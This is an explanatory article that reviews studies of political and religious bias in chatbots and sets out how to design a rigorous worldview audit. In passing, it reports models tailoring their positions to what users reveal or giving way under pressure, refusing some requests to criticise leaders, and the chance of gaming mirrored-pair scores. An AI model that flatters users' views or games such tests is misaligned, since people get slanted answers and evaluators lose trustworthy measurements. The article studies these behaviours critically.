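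With 30 answers per model, each answer is worth more than three percentage points. Arya, Claude and Grok gave 15, 13 and 12 left-only answers, so their order means very little. GPT-5.5 gave 24 and Gemini gave 2, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and one of those answers, on transgender rights, matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately intervened. That's possible, since xAI has changed Grok's answers before, but one matching answer out of 30 is weak evidence of deliberate intervention.

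The Post's instructions explain much of the 80%. A critic on the forum LessWrong quotes them in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The instructions limited each answer to 30 words, required ninth-grade language, and prohibited giving "the essay" a title. With the same instructions, the critic got similar results for GPT-5.5. Removing the word limit cut the left-only share to 62%, and removing all the instructions cut it to 34%. The same changes cut Claude's share from 38% to 16.7% and then to 9.3%.

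Some of the questions were also odd. One asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "no" as the left-leaning answer, though most Republicans would presumably say no as well. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On those questions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time and Claude never did. The percentages are consistent with five answers per question and 11 of the 30 questions dropped, which would mean the dropped questions had produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers.

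So 80% is a bad estimate of how often ChatGPT's users get a one-sided answer. But the Post's test does show that when GPT-5.5's short answers include only one side's argument, it is usually the left's. The model gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. Even if all 11 dropped questions were among the 24, at least 13 left-only answers would remain, against at most one right-only answer. A model equally likely to keep either side's argument would favor the left this heavily about once in 1,100 tries.

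### Loaded questions and mirrored pairs

The Post and the Stanford and Dartmouth team asked mostly plain questions, but real users are often angry. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral prompt, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

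Scores for older models reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so it is hard to tell how bad 0.1 is. The score also doesn't show which side an answer favors, since flattering a conservative and flattering a liberal both raise it. OpenAI did report, however, that charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones.

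That could reflect a left-wing lean or the wording of the prompts, since questions loaded in different ways may deserve different answers. In the charged liberal version of OpenAI's border example, the user asks why the US is "funding racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In the charged conservative version, the user says "our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. A good answer to the first has to discuss the deaths of children, and a good answer to the second has to discuss what soldiers may legally do at a border. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not depend on the slant of the prompt. Taken literally, this would penalise a model for covering different topics in the two answers, even though the questions require it.

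OpenAI could reduce this problem by writing several charged prompts for each side of a topic and having people from both parties check that they were equally heated. Another solution is to use mirrored pairs of prompts, which differ only in political side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics. One pair covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model scored badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

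Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic calls the differences among the top four very small. Comparing the Claude models with GPT-5 is harder because Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and GPT-5 ran without one, though Gemini also ran without one and scored highest.

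Hall objects to companies grading themselves and argues that the public won't trust the results. He also found that models' judgments of slant often differ from people's. Anthropic did check its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. But the two graders' overall scores for the six models had a correlation of 0.86, so the broad ranking probably doesn't depend on Claude judging itself.

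Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 and Claude graded some pairs of answers differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one user was told only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because that user had asked for help and got none. The graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as fair treatment.

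Other graders could skew the results in one direction. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader with the same tendency would rate balanced answers as left-leaning.

Mirrored pairs also work poorly when the two questions deserve different answers. One of Anthropic's task types asks what research backs a claim. If 50 good studies support one party's claim and three weak ones support the other's, accurate answers will be unequal, and the grader will mark the model down for unequal evidence. A model could improve its score by padding the answer for the weak side or leaving out evidence for the strong one.

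Like OpenAI's score, the even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama's 66% means that it often treated the two sides unequally, but it might have favoured the left in every such pair or favoured each side equally often. Anthropic's grader could have recorded which side got the better answer in each pair. Both companies published their tests in autumn 2025 and have released newer models since. According to Hall, Anthropic later included even-handedness scores in the published documentation for Claude Opus 4.5.

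### Essays, poems and blog posts

Many people use chatbots to write, and a slanted essay can reach readers who never saw the prompt. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* test from real requests. They started with 1.77 million user prompts to chatbots and turned the political writing requests into 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about", keeping the users' spelling mistakes. They then combined 1,000 of the templates with 212 issues. Eight models from late 2024 wrote five texts for each prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B rated each text's stance on the issue on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative.

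GPT-4o mini was consistently positive or consistently negative on 111 of the 212 issues, even though the prompts named no side. Nobody would object to some of these slants, such as its negative texts about domestic violence and the Holocaust. But it also wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, and Americans are divided on both. It stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

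For 20 of the issues, the researchers compared four of the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered a yes-or-no question on the website iSideWith. They scored each party's voters from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), and scored the models by the share of texts for and against. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, and their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans.

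This is strong evidence about the direction of the slant, because it comes from thousands of realistic requests per issue. It is less reliable about the distance between models and voters. Suppose 60% of voters support a policy, which gives them a score of +0.2, and a model writes a mildly favourable essay every time. The model scores +1 and seems far more extreme than the voters, though it has only been more consistent. This effect may account for some of the 10 issues, out of 20, on which models scored as more extreme than both parties' voters.

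The names of the issues also matter. "The reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal, so an essay about it will explain why people pursue it. An essay about "restrictions on fossil fuels" might be less favourable. In Chalkidis's results, the lean on climate prompts fell from strong to slight when the wording became more natural, which suggests the effect could be large.

IssueBench also tested requests for a particular side. When asked, GPT-4o mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues and consistently negative ones on 197. Its texts departed most from the request when the requested side went against its default stance, often by including opposing points the user hadn't requested. Someone who asks for an essay against gender-inclusive language may therefore get a weaker one than someone who asks for an essay in favor.

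The eight models had nearly identical leanings. The main exception was that Alibaba's Qwen wrote mostly positively about China's political system, while the others were more negative.

### Criticising presidents and kings

Western models also refuse some requests to criticise authoritarian governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Trump or King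 Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

Answers to the Board's other questions are evidence against the conclusion someone might draw from the refusals alone, that Claude prefers Xi Jinping to Donald Trump. When the Board asked whether people should support various governments, the models that gave an opinion were more likely to endorse the permissive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, but they usually cited the danger to protesters and didn't praise the rulers.

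The danger to users could also explain some of the refusals. A Thai protester can go to prison for a flyer insulting the king, and a chatbot has no way to verify where the flyer will be used. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but a request about protests against the Thai king still suggests that the flyer is for use in Thailand. Asking for a flyer to hand out outside the Thai embassy in Canberra would help separate caution about the user from deference to the ruler. The Board says that its small set of prompts cannot identify a cause.

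Training data is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. The models' own explanations don't help identify the cause. In responses to the Board, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the flyer about Trump.

### Why the results disagree

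Several tests from 2026 ranked the same models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most balanced in the Post's test but came last of five in a test by Vetto, an evaluation firm. Vetto had another model play the user through 54 scenarios, in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged neutrality against 11 criteria. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 30%. Both results could be right, because a model may give both sides when asked once but give way to a user who keeps pushing.

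The direction of Grok's slant also changes between tests. It leaned left in the Stanford and Dartmouth ratings and in the Post's test. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, but Grok's mostly favoured the right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A chatbot that searches X for news could plausibly sound conservative about current events and liberal about the death penalty.

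The tests disagree mainly because they measure different things. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether the US should abolish the death penalty and answers, "Supporters say it deters murder and brings justice to victims' families. But courts have condemned innocent people, and I think life in prison is the better punishment."

This answer is balanced under the Post's method because it contains an argument from each side, but it has a fault under OpenAI's because the model states a political opinion as its own. It would be mostly negative about the death penalty on IssueBench's scale. Americans would probably rate it as leaning left, though less so than the Alibaba model's answer. Anthropic's method can't score it without a response to the opposing request. If the same model wrote equally good essays for and against abolition on request, it would pass Anthropic's test, even though this answer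 shows which side it favors. Each of those essays could fail the Post's test if read alone.

Real answers can also include arguments from both sides and still favor one. The LessWrong critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore GPT-5.5's answers, excluding those to fringe questions. In the first scoring, 81.1% of the answers included arguments from both sides, and in the second, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, so at least half must have done both. All of Claude Opus 4.8's answers gave both sides, but 29.5% still showed a leftward preference.

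This rescoring is the best available answer to the objection that the Post's result was purely an artefact of its instructions. GPT-5.5's answers include conservative arguments when length allows, but they tend to favour the left-leaning side. The preference is mostly mild. The judges rated 67.4% of the answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left.

How the testers accessed the models also matters. Anthropic used system prompts where it could, the Oversight Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the Princeton researchers worked inside real users' ChatGPT accounts.

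### Neutral compared with what?

Whether an answer counts as left-leaning depends on what it is compared with, as the death penalty shows. The Decoder points out that a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that argues against it is to the left of the American public. It is also to the left of Democratic voters, who split almost evenly in IssueBench's data, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. Yet the same answer would be unremarkable in most of Europe, where governments abolished the death penalty long ago. Experts can't settle the matter, because research on deterrence doesn't determine whether it is right for the state to execute a murderer.

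Most economists think that broad tariffs do more harm than good, and a model whose answers match this view is neutral relative to experts. It leans left relative to today's parties, because Trump's Republicans favour tariffs, but it would hardly have leaned at all relative to the parties of 2012. A model's score on a test can therefore shift left when a party changes its position, even if the model's answers stay the same.

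The midpoint between the parties is a convenient baseline for American tests and easy to explain to voters. But it gives odd results when one side's position is a fringe view or a factual mistake. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the US economy. This counts as balance under the Post's method, though many people would consider it a fault.

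The political centre also differs between countries. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes giving models a questionnaire for candidates in the 2022 Danish election. All the models came out in the centre or to the left of it. This is a milder result than many American ones, but the Danish centre accepts a welfare state that would count as well to the left on American tests. The same answer from a model could therefore be left-wing in Ohio and moderate in Denmark.

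Hall proposes separating facts from values. A model should present the main positions fairly where people disagree about values, and state clearly when the evidence is overwhelming. This seems right, though many questions involve both. For example, a model can report that tariffs raise prices and leave open whether keeping a steelworks open is worth the higher prices. If it went straight from the economists' findings to "tariffs are a bad idea", it would be making a value judgement without acknowledging it, and a conservative would be right to object. Someone also has to decide which facts are settled. Hall accepts that this is enormously difficult, and asks companies to be open about how they do it.

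The choice of baseline also affects arguments about what causes slant. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. Two readers could accept all of the study's numbers and still disagree about whether this is bias. One who measures neutrality against the evidence might say that a truthful model should follow the facts, whichever side they favor, while one who measures it against the parties' positions will see a bias that truthfulness training produced by accident.

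### The viral claims

People who said that ChatGPT leans left were right about the direction, at least for American policy questions. Ordinary Americans, the Post, the Post's critic and IssueBench each found a leftward lean in at least one OpenAI model between 2024 and 2026. None of them tested the ChatGPT of January 2023, so the best evidence about that version is still Brookings's work from the time. Anyone who repeats the Post's 80% figure should add that the answers were limited to 30 words.

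Systematic tests give little support to Musk's claim that Grok is the only "non-woke" chatbot. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than its rivals, but its left-only answers still outnumbered its right-only ones. In 2025, Americans of both parties rated xAI's models as more left-leaning than most. Musk's screenshot about stolen land may still show a real difference on that question.

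The tests give less support to the Media Research Center's complaints about Google. Gemini was the least slanted model in both rounds of the public ratings and in the Post's test, and it had the top score in Anthropic's. However, these results are averages over policy topics. Gemini could be fair about school vouchers and unfair about Trump, so we can't use these averages to judge whether it should have put him last in the ranking on antisemitism.

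Most of these tests score a single reply, so they also can't capture a reversal like Claude's in front of Senator Sanders. Vetto's long conversations come closest, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed 43% of them. A failure there doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave in to the user, but such a high rate makes the Sanders episode look less unusual.

Scores on tax and immigration don't help evaluate Smith's designer, Pokluda's one-word answer of "Christianity" or AlterAI's vaccine claims. A chatbot could be balanced between Democrats and Republicans and still tell one user that vaccines cause autism.

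## How should a worldview audit be designed?

A worldview audit is a planned, documented test of the values and positions a chatbot expresses across many topics, including religion, morality, science and party politics. Researchers have already tried nearly all of its parts separately. The order of the steps matters because readers can trust some choices only if the auditor made them before seeing any answers.

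### State the claim and the baseline

The auditor starts by writing down the claim and the result that would count against it. "This chatbot is woke" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the chatbot makes a stronger case for the left when users ask it to argue each side of contested US policies. Without a written claim, almost any answer can count as a fault. The Media Research Center, for example, criticised ChatGPT for giving a definite answer and Claude for not giving one.

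The claim also needs a baseline, the result that would count as no lean. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no system can be completely neutral and offers eight ways to approximate neutrality. An auditor must therefore choose a baseline and defend it. One option is equal treatment of mirrored requests. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes another, that opposing groups should approve of an answer about equally. This test doesn't require the auditor to decide where the political centre is, but an answer could pass it by telling both groups something false that they like.

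The right baseline also depends on what the user asked for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes standards that Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations, developed from interviews with experts. The standards differ by type of prompt. If a user asks for an argument for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the chatbot should correct it without overcorrecting. If a question asks what people should do, the chatbot should present the positions without steering. An auditor who applied a single standard to every prompt would mark a chatbot down for writing a one-sided essay that the user had requested.

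### Choose the questions

Next, the auditor defines the population of questions that the claim covers and draws a sample from it. This prevents the auditor from picking, even unconsciously, the topics where the chatbot is known to do badly.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions matters. The team tested whether models mention religion when people ask everyday moral questions, such as how to practise forgiveness. They surveyed 1,125 Americans about a pool of 343 questions to learn where people expected a religious element in the answer, then kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between those expectations and the models' behaviour. All 27 models mentioned religion less than people expected. The 150 questions are good for checking whether a company has fixed the problem, but they can't show how often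 chatbots leave religion out of moral advice in general, because the team chose questions where chatbots do so. A random 150 of the 343 could have shown how often it happens within the pool.

Most of the questions in the pool came from a good source, WildChat, which is a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Religious groups contributed others that an automated search might have missed. For politics, an auditor could use the bills a parliament voted on in the past two years, or every topic in a long-running opinion survey. Other people made those lists for other purposes, so the auditor can't have biased them. Grouping the items by subject and drawing at random from each group keeps one subject, such as immigration, from dominating.

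For each topic, the auditor writes a pair of matching prompts, one for each side, to test whether the chatbot treats the two sides differently. Each prompt should have several wordings so that one loaded phrase doesn't decide the result. Supporters of each side should check the prompt written for their side, because an auditor can easily write a thoughtful request for one side and a crude one for the other.

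Varying the prompts also makes the bias score more accurate without requiring more answers. When Gan and colleagues spread 200 answers per model over four types of task or framing instead of one, the average error in the score fell by about 40%.

### Hold the conversations

Many audits ask each question once and score the reply, which misses anything the chatbot does only when it has information about the user or when the user presses for an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) included both in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them, the user revealed a view over seven turns of small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The pressing did not hint at which answer the user wanted, so if a model gave different users different answers, the reason was what they had revealed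 earlier.

Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with about 3% for everyone else. These positions were mostly moderate, so the groups differed mainly in how often Claude took one. It never did so when users revealed nothing about themselves, so auditors who asked only the bare question would have concluded that Claude stays out of the debate.

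Suppose an auditor scores answers from 0 (ban all abortions) to 10 (allow all of them) and scores refusals as 5. One chatbot refuses to answer anyone, another tells every user that both sides have merit, and a third gives liberals answers that score 9 and conservatives answers that score 1. All three average 5, although the third tells people what they want to hear. For this reason, Timoneda counted refusals as a separate outcome, including replies that described both sides without taking one.

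Timoneda queried the commercial models through their APIs, so the percentages may not hold in the apps. An audit that makes claims about what the public sees should test the public interface, with memory on and off. Turning memory on in a new account tests very little because the account has no memories yet. The auditor needs either volunteers with real accounts, as in the Princeton study of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms, or test accounts with a history of ordinary chats.

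Each prompt needs several runs, so that one unlucky answer doesn't decide the result. But the benefit of extra runs shrinks quickly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation in which going from one run to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. After five or ten runs, the money is usually better spent on more topics or wordings.

### Fix the analysis, then publish everything

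Before collecting any answers, the auditor should register the analysis plan in a public archive that records the date. Otherwise the auditor can try many comparisons and report only the most striking. In an audit of 200 topics, testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about ten "significant" biases even if the chatbot had none.

Timoneda's registration specified the models, scripts, scoring method and main comparisons. A registered plan can still change if the changes are visible. One dated amendment raised the number of conversations for each combination of model, topic and user from 3 to 50, and the paper labels the analyses that were not in the plan.

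Afterwards, the auditor publishes every prompt and answer, with the date, the model version and the settings. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard summary called a prompt card, which covers the model and its version, the intended use, any data or background text supplied with the prompt, and known limitations. For a chatbot app, the card should also list the account type, memory setting and custom instructions.

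Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test sets private because a company could train its model to do well on published questions without improving on others. That risk is real, but outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair. A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions secret during the audit, publish them all when it ends, and draw new ones from the same population next time. Replacing all the questions makes comparisons between years less precise, which is why Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of theirs the same from one round to the next.

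### Religious, moral and scientific questions

An auditor should score a chatbot's answer to a settled factual question against the evidence, not on whether it treats both sides equally. To find out whether a question is factual, the auditor can ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the answer. Two such people would agree on whether vaccines cause autism, but they could disagree about whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children, because one may care more about parents' freedom and the other about infection. A "balanced" answer to the autism question is therefore a fault, while the auditor should score an answer about school exclusion on whether it presents the main positions fairly.

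When a question combines a factual claim with a policy dispute, the auditor should score the chatbot's handling of each separately. If a user asks whether the state should stop requiring vaccines because they cause autism, the auditor can give one score for correcting the factual claim and another for discussing the requirement fairly. A chatbot that corrects the claim and then lectures the user on civic duty would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

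Timoneda set a target for each topic on a scale from 0 to 10. Abortion had a neutral range of 4 to 6, based on surveys. Climate change had a target of 10, meaning that warming is serious and caused by humans. The target for condemning Nazism was also 10, based partly on the Nuremberg judgments. An auditor could separate the two claims in the climate target, because the human cause of warming is an empirical finding, while how serious a given amount of harm is depends partly on how people value future generations.

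The Nazism target shows that some moral questions are settled in practice, meaning that nearly everyone who might use the audit agrees on them. Others, such as assisted dying, are contested, and the baseline for those is fair presentation. Everyday dilemmas are a third kind. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and recorded how often each model chose options on one side of a cultural divide. They counted no answer as correct, so the results describe each model's values but not whether those values are good.

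An audit needs more than one baseline for questions about religion. If a user asks what Catholics believe about purgatory, the auditor can check the answer against Catholic teaching, whatever the auditor thinks of purgatory. But no shared method settles whether God exists, so on that question the auditor can check only whether the chatbot treats the main positions fairly.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested personal advice with mirrored pairs of prompts, in which a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible moves, and the study tested each one on 20 models. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each group, the study compared the average score for joining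 it with the average for leaving it. On this measure, a model treats the groups equally if it urges caution about every conversion or encourages every conversion.

On average, the models encouraged people to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh more than they encouraged them to leave. The pattern was reversed for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but Israelsen and colleagues rightly decline to call it bias. Some religions don't accept converts, and people who leave some groups can lose their families, so good advice about joining might differ from good advice about leaving.

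Their overall score for each model also needs careful interpretation, because it averages the size of the gap between joining and leaving regardless of direction, so random variation alone makes it positive. If, for illustration, individual scores varied randomly by one point, a perfectly even-handed model would still score about 0.3. An auditor can find this baseline by shuffling the scores and recalculating.

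Wingate and colleagues used Americans' expectations as their baseline. This can reveal omissions, which mirrored pairs miss if the chatbot ignores every religion equally. But the same answers might look too religious to a sample of Swedes, and an answer most people expect isn't necessarily good advice.

A creationist could object that treating the age of the Earth as settled already assumes a worldview. No audit can satisfy everyone on this point. But if an audit reports factual scores separately from fairness scores, a reader who rejects the factual baseline can still use the rest.

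### Score the answers

Raters shouldn't know which chatbot wrote an answer, whether memory was on, or what result the auditor expects. They should also come from different sides of the issue being audited, such as Democrats and Republicans for tax policy, or members of several faiths and people with none for religion. Experts, rather than a politically balanced panel, should judge factual questions such as whether an answer about vaccines is accurate. Israelsen and colleagues checked their AI judge against six people from their own research group. Those six agreed closely with each other, but their agreement doesn't show whether a Jehovah's Witness would read the same replies in the same way.

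Raters also need written rules. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, gave its AI judges an eight-part definition of neutrality. Among other things, articles had to separate facts from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views, so a judge could not reward an article for giving a fringe view equal space.

The auditor should report how well the raters agree, corrected for chance, because two raters who pass nearly every answer will mostly agree even if they choose which answers to fail at random. Cohen's kappa makes this correction with the formula (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

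Even experts with detailed rules agree only moderately on political slant. In Goldfarb and colleagues' test, two experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether answers were neutral and 0.65 on which way the answers leaned, just below the company's own minimum of 0.67. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* likewise found that people struggle to score single answers consistently, although their scores follow the same overall trend as an AI judge's. An audit's averages are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

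At a minute per answer, one person would need 333 hours to rate 20,000 answers, so large audits rely on AI judges, which can disagree sharply. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge the same medical answers, for example on whether they told the patient to seek care. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.118. One pair of judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about specialists and lab tests but had a kappa of zero. Two judges reached opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about whether patients whose messages lacked detail were more likely to be told to seek care. A researcher using only one of those judges could have reported a significant result without knowing that the other contradicted it.

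Newer and larger judges agree much more. The two in Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a kappa of 0.885 on whether an answer took a position. But agreement between AI judges doesn't show that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.92 with each other but only 0.74 with a human coder's.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leans, and they agreed closely. As a check, the judges also scored three prepared answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-leaning answer averaged 50 and the right-leaning one −62, but the balanced one averaged 15.5, with hardly any disagreement between the judges. Either the answer wasn't quite balanced or all three judges misplaced the scale's zero.

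An error like this matters a great deal when an auditor reports that one chatbot leans left by 15 points, but it matters less when the auditor compares two chatbots, provided the judges make the same error with both. To reveal the error, the auditor could mix in some answers that people from both parties have rated as balanced.

AI judges therefore need checking against people, on a random sample of the audit's own answers. How the sample is chosen strongly affects how good the judge looks. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, had two people score 50 pairs of answers, half of them picked because they were hard to judge. Across all 50, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.25 lower than their agreement with each other. On the randomly chosen half, the gap was 0.12 (0.69 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues deliberately checked their judges on the condition where the judges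 disagreed most, and found a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. Israelsen and colleagues got 0.90 on 28 replies spread evenly from very discouraging to very encouraging, which is easier than telling apart the many replies near the middle.

A panel of AI judges helps if the auditor tracks when the judges disagree. On a set of difficult answers, the majority verdict of Gan and colleagues' three judges matched the final human label 76% of the time, rising to 91% when all three agreed. An auditor could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers. No judge should be the only one to score answers from its own company's model.

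Some useful measures need no judge. The Algorithms+Elections Project also recorded the length of each answer, the sources it cited and which candidate it named first.

### Compare chatbots without a neutral standard

When people can't agree on any baseline, an auditor can ask whether one chatbot differs from others on a particular subject, without deciding which is right.

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put the same 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight chatbots. An AI judge scored each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. For each question, they subtracted the median score of the other chatbots from the score of the chatbot being audited. If DeepSeek scored 6 on a question where the others had a median of 2, its deviation was 4. The overall result was the median deviation across all the questions. They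 also used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and measured how far the audited chatbot's answers were from the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 stood out by both methods when run on the company's own service, but not when run on Amazon's servers. Neither version stood out on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. These two comparisons make the result much more convincing, and they are about as close as an outsider can get to evidence of cause. If DeepSeek just wrote in an unusual style, it would have stood out on American topics too. And since both versions share a name and a design, the difference probably comes from something the company adds to its own service, such as a filter or hidden instructions.

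However, the method can't detect a lean that all the chatbots share, which is a major limitation. If every model favours the left on abortion, none of them will stand out. The result also depends on the comparison group, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that a group of mostly Chinese models might have produced a different result.

When Didenko and colleagues changed the language, the topic or the role a model had to play, scores sometimes moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. "Model A chooses the traditional option more often than model B" was therefore a safer conclusion than "model A is 60% traditional".

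An auditor can also compare a chatbot's answers on political topics with its answers on trivial ones. Timoneda included the question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six models shifted towards the user's opinion. Models that refused to take sides on abortion were therefore able to agree with users, but something in their training or instructions restrained them on politics.

### How precise is an audit of 20,000 answers?

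Suppose an audit covers 200 randomly chosen policy topics. Each has a left-wing and a right-wing prompt, in five wordings, with ten runs of each, so the chatbot writes 200 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 20,000 answers. Raters score each answer from 1 to 7 for how strong a case it makes for the side the user asked about. On average, the left-wing prompts score 0.10 points higher. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

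The simplest calculation treats the answers as independent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of 10,000 is 1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the lean would be 0.06 to 0.14, and the auditor would report that the chatbot favours the left.

The other calculation first finds the difference between the two sides on each topic, which gives 200 numbers. If their standard deviation is 1, the margin of error is 1.96 × 1/√200, or about 0.14. The lean could then be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.24, so the audit has not shown that the chatbot favours either side.

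The second calculation is the right one for a claim about policy topics in general. The 100 answers about rent control show very precisely how the chatbot treats that topic, but they provide almost no information about how it treats gun laws. The main uncertainty comes from which 200 topics were drawn, since a different 200 might have included more where the chatbot favours the right. For a general claim, the 20,000 answers therefore provide only as much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

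More runs of each wording would hardly reduce the margin. The variance of the topic differences (their standard deviation squared) is 1. Suppose all of the 1.5 comes from random variation between answers on the same topic. With 50 answers per side, this noise accounts for only 0.09 of the variance, and real differences between topics account for the other 0.91. Even infinitely many runs would therefore reduce the margin only from 0.14 to 0.13. Using the same 20,000 answers to cover 2,000 topics, with one run of each wording, would reduce it to about 0.06.

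The smaller margin of 0.04 applies only to how the chatbot treats these 200 topics in these wordings. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for tests of ability, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. An auditor can legitimately measure either, but one who reports the smaller margin shouldn't present it under the general claim "this chatbot leans left".

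Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied these methods to tests of language models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites that paper's warning that naive calculations can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more, which is about the ratio of 0.14 to 0.04. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues made this correction for repeated topics and user profiles, the large effects of a question's framing and the user's ideology remained, but several small effects of the user's race and age did not.

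An average close to zero can also hide large differences on individual topics. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a bell curve, the chatbot favours one side or the other by more than a point on roughly three topics in ten. The auditor should publish the result for every topic, so that readers can see whether those topics have something in common.

### A test that fits in a day

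A journalist or campaigner with a screenshot and one free day can't do all this, but can gather far better evidence than the screenshot. Suppose the complaint is that a chatbot will write jokes about priests but not about imams.

1. Write down the claim and what would count against it. Here, the claim fails if the chatbot refuses both requests about equally often.
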